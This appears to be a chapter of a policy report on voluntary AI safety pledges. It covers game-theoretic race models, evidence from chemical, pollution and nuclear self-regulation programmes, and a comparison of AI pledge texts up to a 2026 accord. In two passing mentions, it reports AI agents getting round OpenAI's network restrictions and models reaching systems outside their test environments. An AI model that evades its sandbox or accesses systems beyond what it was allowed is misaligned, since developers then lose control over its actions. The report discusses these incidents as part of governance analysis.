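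The race model predicts that developers will shorten their tests when a rival draws close and be more careful when they are well ahead. If they test just as thoroughly in both situations, something the model omits is making them keep their promises.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Two models from 2026 cover what happens when one company does hold back. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition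 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

In this model, if rivals believe one firm's commitment to move more cautiously, they have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too. But a company will struggle to make that commitment credible when it can rewrite its own safety policy.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how far such restraint would go. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Delay is useful because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan writes V for the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the accumulated danger. A racing company accepts that month only if

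V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each company counts only its own 1/N share of the danger it adds. If a rule slowed all the companies together, a month's delay would be worthwhile whenever V ≥ r, because nobody's odds of winning would change. With Gan's values (N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), a racing company would accept a month's delay only for a reduction of at least 8.3%, while a reduction of 0.25% would be enough under the common rule.

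If one of the three companies slows to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The common rule would lower it to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

Gan also applies the model to the 2026 accord, which requires audits but sets no limit on speed. If the audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%. The companies would offset part of the reduction by racing faster, raising capability research to 75% of their computing power.

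These percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the model would reproduce the 50% research share. If the danger at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The best common rule would also cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, practically a halt, partly because the companies in the model get no benefit from serving customers along the way.

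The two models also disagree about how rivals respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down after a company makes a credible commitment. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one company can make the others speed up if the prize is small compared with the rest of what the companies stand to gain. Evidence of how competitors respond after a developer publicly delays a model would help settle this.

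### A pledge that makes a law less likely

A company may also make a promise to head off a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) developed the standard model of this strategy to explain why firms reduce pollution voluntarily. People who suffer from the pollution can campaign for a law, but organising a campaign is expensive. The firms clean up a little first, so the campaigners have less to gain from a law. If the remaining gain is smaller than the cost of a campaign, nobody campaigns and no law passes.

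The company's side of the decision is simple arithmetic. Let L be what the law would cost the company, k the cost of the pledge, q₀ the chance of the law without the pledge and q₁ the chance with it. The company pledges if k is less than (q₀ − q₁) × L. Take L = 100 and k = 15:

| | Law is a real threat | Law is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the law without a pledge | 50% | 10% |
| Expected cost without a pledge | 50 | 10 |
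| Chance of the law with a pledge | 20% | 4% |
| Expected cost with a pledge | 15 + 20 = 35 | 15 + 4 = 19 |
| Decision | Pledge | Do not pledge |

In both columns the pledge cuts the chance of a law by three-fifths, but that cut is worth 30 to the company in one column and 6 in the other. With these costs, the company pledges only if the chance of a law is above 25%.

The same arithmetic explains why a promise may not last. If the 15 is a yearly cost, the company can repeat the calculation every year. If an election reduces the chance of a law from 50% to 10%, a company that was right to make the promise would now save money by dropping it.

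Even a pledge that the company keeps can leave society worse off if it makes a law less likely. Suppose the law would prevent harm worth 300 and the pledge alone would prevent harm worth 40. Without the pledge, the law has a 50% chance of passing, so the public's expected benefit is 150. Subtracting the company's expected cost of 50 leaves a net gain of 100. With the pledge, the law's chance falls to 20%. The expected benefit is then 60 from the law and 32 from the pledge in case the law fails, or 92 in total. Subtracting the company's expected cost of 35 leaves a net gain of 57. The pledge therefore saves the company 15 but reduces the public's expected benefit by 58.

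This result depends on the law being good. If the law prevented harm worth only 50, at the same cost of 100, society would be better off with the pledge. People who think legislators would regulate AI badly can therefore accept the model and still welcome voluntary commitments.

Maxwell and colleagues' own model is more favorable to pledges than this example, because the campaigners in it decide for themselves whether to campaign. They hold back only if the pledge leaves them at least as well off as a campaign would, after subtracting the cost of campaigning. This protects the public only if people know what the pledge will deliver and the company keeps it. Outsiders cannot see how thoroughly a developer tested an AI model the way they can see that a river is cleaner. Each person may also leave the campaigning to someone else.

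Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers a government that turns to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger. The agreement is weak, but it doesn't displace a law. The 2023 White House commitments may be an example of such an agreement.

The model fits frontier AI in several ways, since developers lobby on bills and can choose pledges that legislators will notice. It fits less well in treating the industry as one firm that faces one law. When a law fails, all developers benefit, including those that promised nothing, so each would prefer that the others make the promises. A pledge can also make a law easier to write. California's SB 53 requires a document much like the one that companies promised at Seoul to publish.

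If companies make safety promises mainly to forestall laws, we would expect them to make promises when a law looks likely, weaken them once the threat recedes, and oppose bills that would make the same promises binding. The timing of a pledge is weak evidence of this motive by itself, because companies have other reasons to volunteer. Innes and Sam (2008) list several from environmental policy, including avoiding liability, boycotts and inspections, and encouraging strict standards that hurt competitors more. Lyon adds in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that cutting pollution may save money. A company that keeps an expensive promise long after the threat of a law has gone must have a reason like these or care about safety for its own sake.

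### Sharing a reputation with careless companies

When outsiders cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, an accident at one damages them all. This gives careful companies a reason to bring careless ones into a common pledge, and a pledge with more members also looks more like a substitute for a law. But a careless company can join without changing its practices, which is called free-riding.

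Suppose joining a safety pledge is worth 20 to any company, because customers and politicians think better of it. Keeping the promise costs a careful company 5, since it already does most of what the pledge requires, and costs a careless one 30. The careful company gains 15 by joining and keeping the promise. If nobody checks, the careless company can join, ignore the promise and gain the full 20, so it has a stronger incentive to join even though it deserves the credit less.

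Outsiders may eventually notice that some members are breaking the promise. If the value of membership falls in proportion to the share of members that keep the promise, it drops below 5 once fewer than a quarter do, and careful companies then have no reason to stay either.

Now suppose an inspector catches half of the companies that cheat, and those caught are expelled and lose another 30 from bad publicity. Cheating then has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, so the careless company stays out. Membership again shows that a company keeps the promise, but the careless company is no safer than before, because keeping the promise would still cost it 10 more than membership is worth.

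The careless company will change its conduct only if staying out also brings a large enough loss. If a regulator, insurers or large customers impose a loss of 15 on outsiders, the company does best by joining and complying, because it loses 10 by keeping the promise and 12.5 on average by cheating.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points to two American programmes. Responsible Care, in the chemical industry, has no agreement with a regulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has one with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose real penalties. The paper suggests that this may be why people generally consider the nuclear programme more successful.

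AI developers only partly share a reputation. A serious accident would probably bring suspicion and new laws on all of them, but customers can tell OpenAI's products from Anthropic's. Expulsion is also a weaker threat than in the example, because an expelled developer could keep training models and the remaining members would have to compete with it. Those members may therefore prefer to overlook a violation.

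If companies are free-riding, they should keep promises that outsiders can check more often than promises they cannot. A company that signed only for the credit will publish a safety framework, because everyone would notice if it did not, but skimp on the tests behind it. If a pledge has no sanctions, its members should also behave little better than similar companies that never joined.

### When cooperation is stable

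Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out what makes a company willing to cooperate, meaning that it keeps its safety work at an agreed level. The company expects a payoff of a if it and its rival both keep the promise, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. It believes the rival will keep the promise with probability p. It cooperates if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

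Five conditions therefore favour cooperation:

1. The companies trust each other (high p).
2. They gain a lot when both keep the promise (high a).
3. A company loses little if it keeps the promise and its rival does not (b is not too low).
4. A company gains little by cheating a rival that keeps its word (low c).
5. Both suffer if neither keeps the promise (low d).

In one example, a company's payoff is 8 if both companies keep the promise (a), 0 if only its rival cheats (b), 10 if only it cheats (c) and 3 if both cheat (d). This is a prisoner's dilemma: cheating is better whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust helps. Trust can help only if c is less than a. If punishment by customers or courts reduces c to 7, the company will keep the promise as long as it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too.

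It is uncertain which set of numbers describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing increases the danger to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race too. Some executives talk as if they agree. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. However, executives can make such statements without giving anything up.

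Companies that meet repeatedly can also punish a broken promise later. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how high the rate of disaster would be if both raced:

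- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and they cannot keep to a safe pace forever.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm does what it expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer stable, and restraint is.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The lower one is the extra profit growth a firm gets when both race instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper one is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing.

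In the middle range, restraint also depends on how quickly a firm notices that its rival has sped up. If development stays secret for long enough, the firm that cheats builds a lead that no later punishment can undo. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators who work inside a company could help. This is a point in favour of the permanent access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026.

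Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous. Their result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because the teams in their model choose a safety level once, so knowing a rival's capability only tells them how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they learn. Frontier developers make decisions repeatedly, so the newer model is more realistic on this point.

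Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. When the firms only half trust each other, faster detection can make waiting more attractive and break an agreement to stop at once. If they trust each other very little, neither ever stops.

All these models treat a promise as either kept or broken. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that in practice companies can cooperate partially, that a company may neglect safety without intending to, and that when an agreement is vague, rivals have no clear violation to respond to. Promises that include a number and a date should therefore last longer than promises to act responsibly.

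People in a laboratory behaved partly as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one a step and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to their choices, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and neither did the players' general attitude to risk. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to take more risks when behind, though this result was less consistent.

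The researchers found these last two patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The players were also individuals who risked only their own winnings, while a developer's board answers to investors and a disaster would harm everyone. But if companies react the same way, a company is most likely to break its promise just after a competitor breaks one, even if the danger has not changed.

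## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

If nobody checks a pledge or punishes companies that break it, members can free-ride and should behave no better than similar companies that never joined. American pollution programmes are a good place to test this prediction, because economists have emissions data for both groups. Since 1987, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required all factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and it collects the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory.

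### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded in 1989 with the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

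Members accepted six codes with over 100 management practices, which covered procedures rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but gave no figure, so each company chose its own target, much as an AI developer chooses the thresholds in its safety framework. Companies also graded their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for poor performance during the 1990s.

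*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tracked about 1,500 chemical firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the industry's voluntary programme in 1990. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members.

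The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the decade, so the association could still report a large decline among its members. Anyone who looked only at those members might have credited Responsible Care with the decline.

King and Lenox have better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

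A harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. If firms whose pollution was unusually hard to cut joined to get help, members would compare badly even if the programme worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, pressure from local regulators on a company's New Jersey plant gives the company more reason to join Responsible Care, but gives its Louisiana plant no direct reason to pollute more or less. Using such differences across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions.

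The method is unreliable if the company uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana. The estimate also changed with the sample, since an earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, found no statistically significant average effect. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution, but the increase found in the later version is less certain.

King and Lenox suggest how a pledge could make conduct worse. Membership is a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can show that it followed accepted practice. Once pressure from neighbours and regulators eases, the company may put less effort into reducing its pollution.

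Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Over the same years, members' plants had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year than comparable plants on a cautious estimate, and 2.99 fewer (69%) on a less cautious one. One likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Voluntary programmes may therefore work best when they help companies do what is already in their interest. If the same holds for AI, developers will be more likely to keep a promise to protect their models from theft than a promise to delay a profitable release.

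In 2002, an industry representative answered critics by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005, the industry required independent auditors to certify every member's management system. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

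In a 2013 draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado give two facts that may explain this. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and meeting goals, but they did not require any particular level of emissions. By 2002 the law also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for a voluntary programme to add. The draft also cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut their emissions more than others. So outside audits can help, but an audit of procedures may change nothing. The annual audits that Google proposes for AI developers would at first have the same weakness.

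### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, through its 33/50 programme, the EPA invited companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from their 1988 level. Of the 10,167 companies the EPA eventually invited, 1,294 joined. They faced no penalty if they missed the target or dropped out, and the main official reward was favourable publicity, including certificates. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

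Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies up to 1993 and found that joining led to a significant fall in releases. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at 19 groups of manufacturing industries up to 1995 and concluded that releases would have fallen anyway. (Madhu Khanna wrote the earlier paper and Neha Khanna the later one.)

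The disagreement comes largely from how each pair treated reductions unrelated to the programme. A company that had cut its releases by 10% every year since 1988 could join in 1991, continue at the same rate and look like a successful participant, although joining had changed nothing. When Vidovic and Khanna accounted for such earlier reductions, and for other factors that lowered all companies' releases in a given year, the effect that Khanna and Damon had found disappeared.

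Bi and Khanna (2008) point out in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* that companies had several other reasons to cut these chemicals. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was already phasing out two of the 17 because they damage the ozone layer. Releases of those two fell by 86%, compared with 40% for the rest. A 1990 law had also listed the chemicals for future air pollution standards, so some firms may have cut releases early to prepare. The first published figures on toxic releases had also embarrassed some heavy polluters into acting before the EPA sent any invitations.

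Innes and Sam studied 319 manufacturing firms and found that the programme led participants to reduce their pollution, even after allowing for general trends. Participants also received fewer inspections and enforcement actions after joining, although the EPA had said that membership would make no difference to enforcement. Companies seem to have joined partly because they expected this reward. If so, some of the success that looks purely voluntary came from the power of the regulator that ran the programme.

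Later studies looked at individual plants, because the EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. In Bi and Khanna's data, participating companies owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had joined. Studies of whole companies therefore included many plants that had promised nothing. Bi and Khanna compared the 1,033 with all other eligible plants, 12,463 in total, and found that participants cut their releases 35% faster each year. The effect came from plants that joined in the first year, and those that joined later did no better than plants that never joined. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), confirms that participants cut releases faster and adds that the effect looks weaker in company-level data.

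*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) used a different comparison and found no effect. Among 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined, it compared those that had made their own commitment with those that had not. If a company's decision to join led it to clean up all its plants, this comparison would miss the benefit. Bi and Khanna's comparison could instead overstate the benefit, because pollution at plants in companies that joined may already have been following a different trend, and statistical corrections can remove only part of that difference. Together, the studies suggest that 33/50 had at most a modest effect, mainly among the companies that joined first.

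The effect of AI pledges is hard to measure for the same reason. A count of Seoul signatories with safety frameworks includes Anthropic, whose framework is older than the pledge, just as the EPA's total included reductions from before 1991.

### What makes companies follow through

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes from 1999 to 2007, counting only measurable changes in outcomes such as pollution, recycling and time spent in breach of the law. They concluded that the programmes fell short of expectations, according to the trade publication Environmental Protection (2008). Darnall attributed this partly to weak goals, since a member can meet a programme's requirements without much effort, while a company outside it may have set itself a specific and difficult target.

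Nine studies are a small base, since the United States had more than 200 such programmes at national and regional level and economists had closely examined only a few. A review of case studies in Resources (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reached a similar conclusion. It found a useful role for voluntary programmes but no convincing evidence of dramatic improvement, and advised against relying on them to achieve major changes in behaviour.

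Some companies do keep their promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police their own compliance with the law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

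Inspection and threats therefore had different effects. A company that promises to improve while it faces punishment may only want to avoid the punishment, and it can stop trying once the danger has passed. Regular inspection continues after the promise, and because it covers competitors too, a company that keeps its word has less reason to fear that they are gaining by cheating. The finding about poor compliers suggests that a pledge is unlikely to reform the most careless companies. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

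This qualifies King and Lenox's view that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from informed outsiders. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes have an impartial check on compliance and some outside source of discipline, such as a government's threat to regulate or pressure from campaign groups. On either account, a promise with no outside inspection is unlikely to do much.

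### The nuclear operators' institute

The best-known success is in nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and raise standards. Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He found that safety practices were appalling before the accident and improved dramatically after it, and that INPO was a powerful force behind the improvement.

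The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect each site. The inspectors know from their own work where problems are likely to be, and managers will find it hard to dismiss criticism from people who do the same job. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Jack Devanney, a critic of the official nuclear regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A utility that refused inspection would therefore struggle to stay in business.

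The companies also have a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, if an accident exhausts the insurance of one reactor's owner, the owners of all the others must contribute to the compensation. The public might also turn against nuclear power altogether after another serious accident. Rees's title refers to this situation, in which a careful operator could lose its business because of a careless operator hundreds of miles away.

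INPO can take its concerns about a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC did its own inspection and ordered a shutdown. Plant managers knew that INPO might share its criticism with the NRC, so INPO could keep most of it private and still be taken seriously.

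Unlike the evidence on pollution, the evidence for INPO cannot come from comparing members with similar companies that stayed out, because every American nuclear operator joined at about the same time. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and the operators had just seen an accident turn a reactor into a ruinous loss. Rees's interviews make a good case that INPO mattered, but they cannot separate its effect from these other causes.

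The system has also failed. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors were so worried about possible corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they prepared an emergency order to shut it down. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances. In February 2002, workers found that a corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. More than twenty years of peer inspection had not prevented the damage, and the regulator backing it up had delayed acting.

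### How far these cases carry over to AI

The table compares the three programmes with frontier AI on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | 33/50 | INPO | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 130 to 160 firms in the 1990s | 1,294 companies | All US nuclear operators | Six companies in the 2026 accord, twenty in the Seoul commitments |
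| Measure of harm | Yearly toxic releases from each plant, by law | The same | Faults and near misses, which expert inspectors can see | No common measure; developers publish different tests |
| Shared liability | Reputation only | Little | Shared compensation after a major accident, as well as reputation | Reputation only, and only in part |
| Regulator | Enforced pollution law, but not the programme's codes | Ran the programme, but could not enforce its targets | Could close a plant | Federal testing is voluntary; California can enforce a developer's own framework |

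The handful of frontier AI developers can watch one another more easily than 1,294 manufacturers can, and each has a large enough stake in the industry's reputation to make some sacrifices for it. In this respect frontier AI is more like nuclear power than chemicals. But nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in their own territories at prices that public officials approved. A utility lost few customers by spending a month on repairs, and it could tell another utility how it had fixed a fault without giving away an advantage. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. An American body with real penalties would also leave out the Chinese companies among the Seoul signatories.

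Harm from AI is much harder to measure than pollution. King and Lenox could detect the failure of Responsible Care only because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals in the same units. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is now one of them. Nobody could repeat the study on the 2023 White House commitments, because there are no equivalent figures for companies that signed and companies that did not.

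Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to reveal which plants are careful, so inspectors look at smaller failures that could lead to one. AI developers have such failures too, including the agents that got round OpenAI's network restrictions in 2026. If every developer had to report them in a common format, outsiders could compare how often each developer's controls fail, though a developer that looks harder for failures would also report more. INPO's inspectors also know what a well-run reactor looks like, whereas AI experts do not yet agree on what counts as a well-controlled frontier model. A visiting team from another developer might therefore share its host's blind spots.

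The nuclear comparison is weakest on shared liability. No law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI, and Google might even gain customers from one. Legislators could create a shared fund on the nuclear model, and insurers might then insist on inspections, if they were willing to cover the risk at all. Until such a fund exists, developers have roughly the same incentive that chemical companies had after Bhopal, which was to protect the industry's image. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can do this by trying to change public opinion instead of addressing the underlying problem.

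The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could copy INPO's peer inspections fairly quickly, since its founders employ many of the people who know how to test these models. But it would lack the recourse INPO had when a plant's managers would not listen, because no federal agency can order an AI system shut down the way the NRC can order a nuclear plant shut down.

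## What AI companies have promised, compared text by text

A pledge with a figure and a date, such as the 33/50 target, is easier to check than a list of good practices like Responsible Care's. The pledges AI developers have made since 2023 vary in the same way.

A promise is precise if two people who knew all the facts would agree on whether the company had kept it. It is checkable if people outside the company can find out those facts. A promise to publish a report on every major model is both. A promise to keep unreleased models on computers with no internet connection is precise, but outsiders would have to take the company's word for it.

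Readers can judge from a pledge's text how precise it is and, largely, how easily it can be checked, but they can't tell what the company does. A developer may ignore a precise promise or do far more than a vague one requires.

None of the four main AI pledges includes a penalty, and only the Seoul commitments had a deadline when the companies made them.

| | 2023 White House commitments | Seoul commitments, 2024 | 2026 accord | Dumfries House Principles, 2026 |
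|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, later 16 | Sixteen companies, later 20 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | No list; several developers took part in the drafting |
| Most specific duty | Test major new models with the help of outside experts | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's own thresholds | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Let people appeal to a human in the most consequential decisions |
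| Deadline | None | Safety framework by the February 2025 summit in Paris | None at first; the companies accepted dates on 3 December | None |
| Verifier | None | None | An auditor or evaluator that each company appoints | None |
| Publication duty | A report on each significant new model | A safety framework, with exceptions for sensitive material | None at first; a roadmap by 31 December | None |
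| Sanction | None | None | None | None |

A consumer-protection agency could still treat a broken promise as deception, but it would have an easier case if the promise was precise.

### From a list of activities to a rule about stopping

In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to:

1. test models with "red teams", people inside and outside the company who try to make a model cause harm;
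2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell whether sound or images come from AI;
6. publish what each significant new model can and cannot do, and what people should not use it for;
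7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

Outsiders can check the rewards, the labels and the public reports fairly easily. They can learn about red-team tests only from what a company publishes, and about how well it protects its model weights mostly when that protection fails. Promises to "work toward" something or give it priority are hard to break, because a small effort arguably satisfies them.

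Even the checkable promises have gaps. The promise on labels covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its labelling method, and it sets no deadline for developing that method, so a company that never finished it would never break the promise. The promise on testing applies to major public releases, so a developer could use a powerful new model internally for months without testing it under the pledge.

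At Seoul in May 2024, companies reaffirmed all eight promises in slightly different words and added stronger ones. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", during training. Each also made the most demanding commitment in the four pledges, which was not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds.

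The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. Suppose one company's threshold is a model that gives a novice useful help in making a biological weapon, and another's is a model that lets a novice make one without any other help. The same model could cross the first threshold but not the second, and both companies would be keeping the same promise. Companies are supposed to get "input from trusted actors" on their thresholds, including governments where appropriate, but nobody outside the company has to approve them.

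A company may also change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons. This makes sense while the science is young, but a developer close to its own threshold can raise that threshold without clearly breaking the pledge. Journalists and researchers would at least notice, because the change must be published.

The Seoul transparency commitment lets companies withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and each company decides whether that is the case. The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The simplest commitment, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is therefore the easiest to check.

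### The 2026 accord, clause by clause

The idea for the 2026 accord came about a week before the signing. According to Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, it grew out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win support for it. This account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Semafor and Politico. Two of these sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

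Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments. All six companies that signed were already Seoul signatories, so each had already promised to stop if it could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds. The accord covers how a company checks itself, and has no thresholds or rule about when to stop.

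*Internal controls.* Each company must "implement robust internal controls", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They apply during training as well as deployment, so unlike the 2023 promise on testing, they also cover models the public has not seen.

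The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this wording to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models had reached systems outside their test environments. The companies had disclosed the incidents only weeks or months earlier, and a legislature would rarely respond so fast. This clause is the easiest for an outsider to test, because the victim of a break-in may report it. Read strictly, though, the clause commits companies only to having controls for this purpose. A break-in would be evidence of a broken promise, but the company could reply that its controls were robust and had failed anyway.

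*An empowered internal team.* Each company must empower an internal team to ensure that the controls work as intended and that problems are fixed. The accord doesn't define "empower". A team that can halt a launch would qualify, but perhaps so would one that can only write to the chief executive. The accord also sets no time limit for fixing a problem, beyond a general statement that companies should resolve issues promptly.

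*Outside assessment.* Each company must work with an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and may choose either. An auditor usually checks whether a company follows its procedures, while an evaluator tests what a model can do. Either one must assess whether the controls are operating as intended, but the company decides what it intends, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The audits under Responsible Care had a similar weakness. The accord also does not define "independent", which leaves open how a developer can make an auditor truly independent.

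An independent committee of the board must oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside assessor, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This lets an auditor raise concerns with people senior to the managers who want to release a model quickly. But the companies did not promise to publish the reports or send them to a government agency, so the public might never learn that an audit had gone badly.

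The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a closing passage in which the companies accept that governments may later have good reason to make the steps legally binding, and commit to taking them even if no law requires it.

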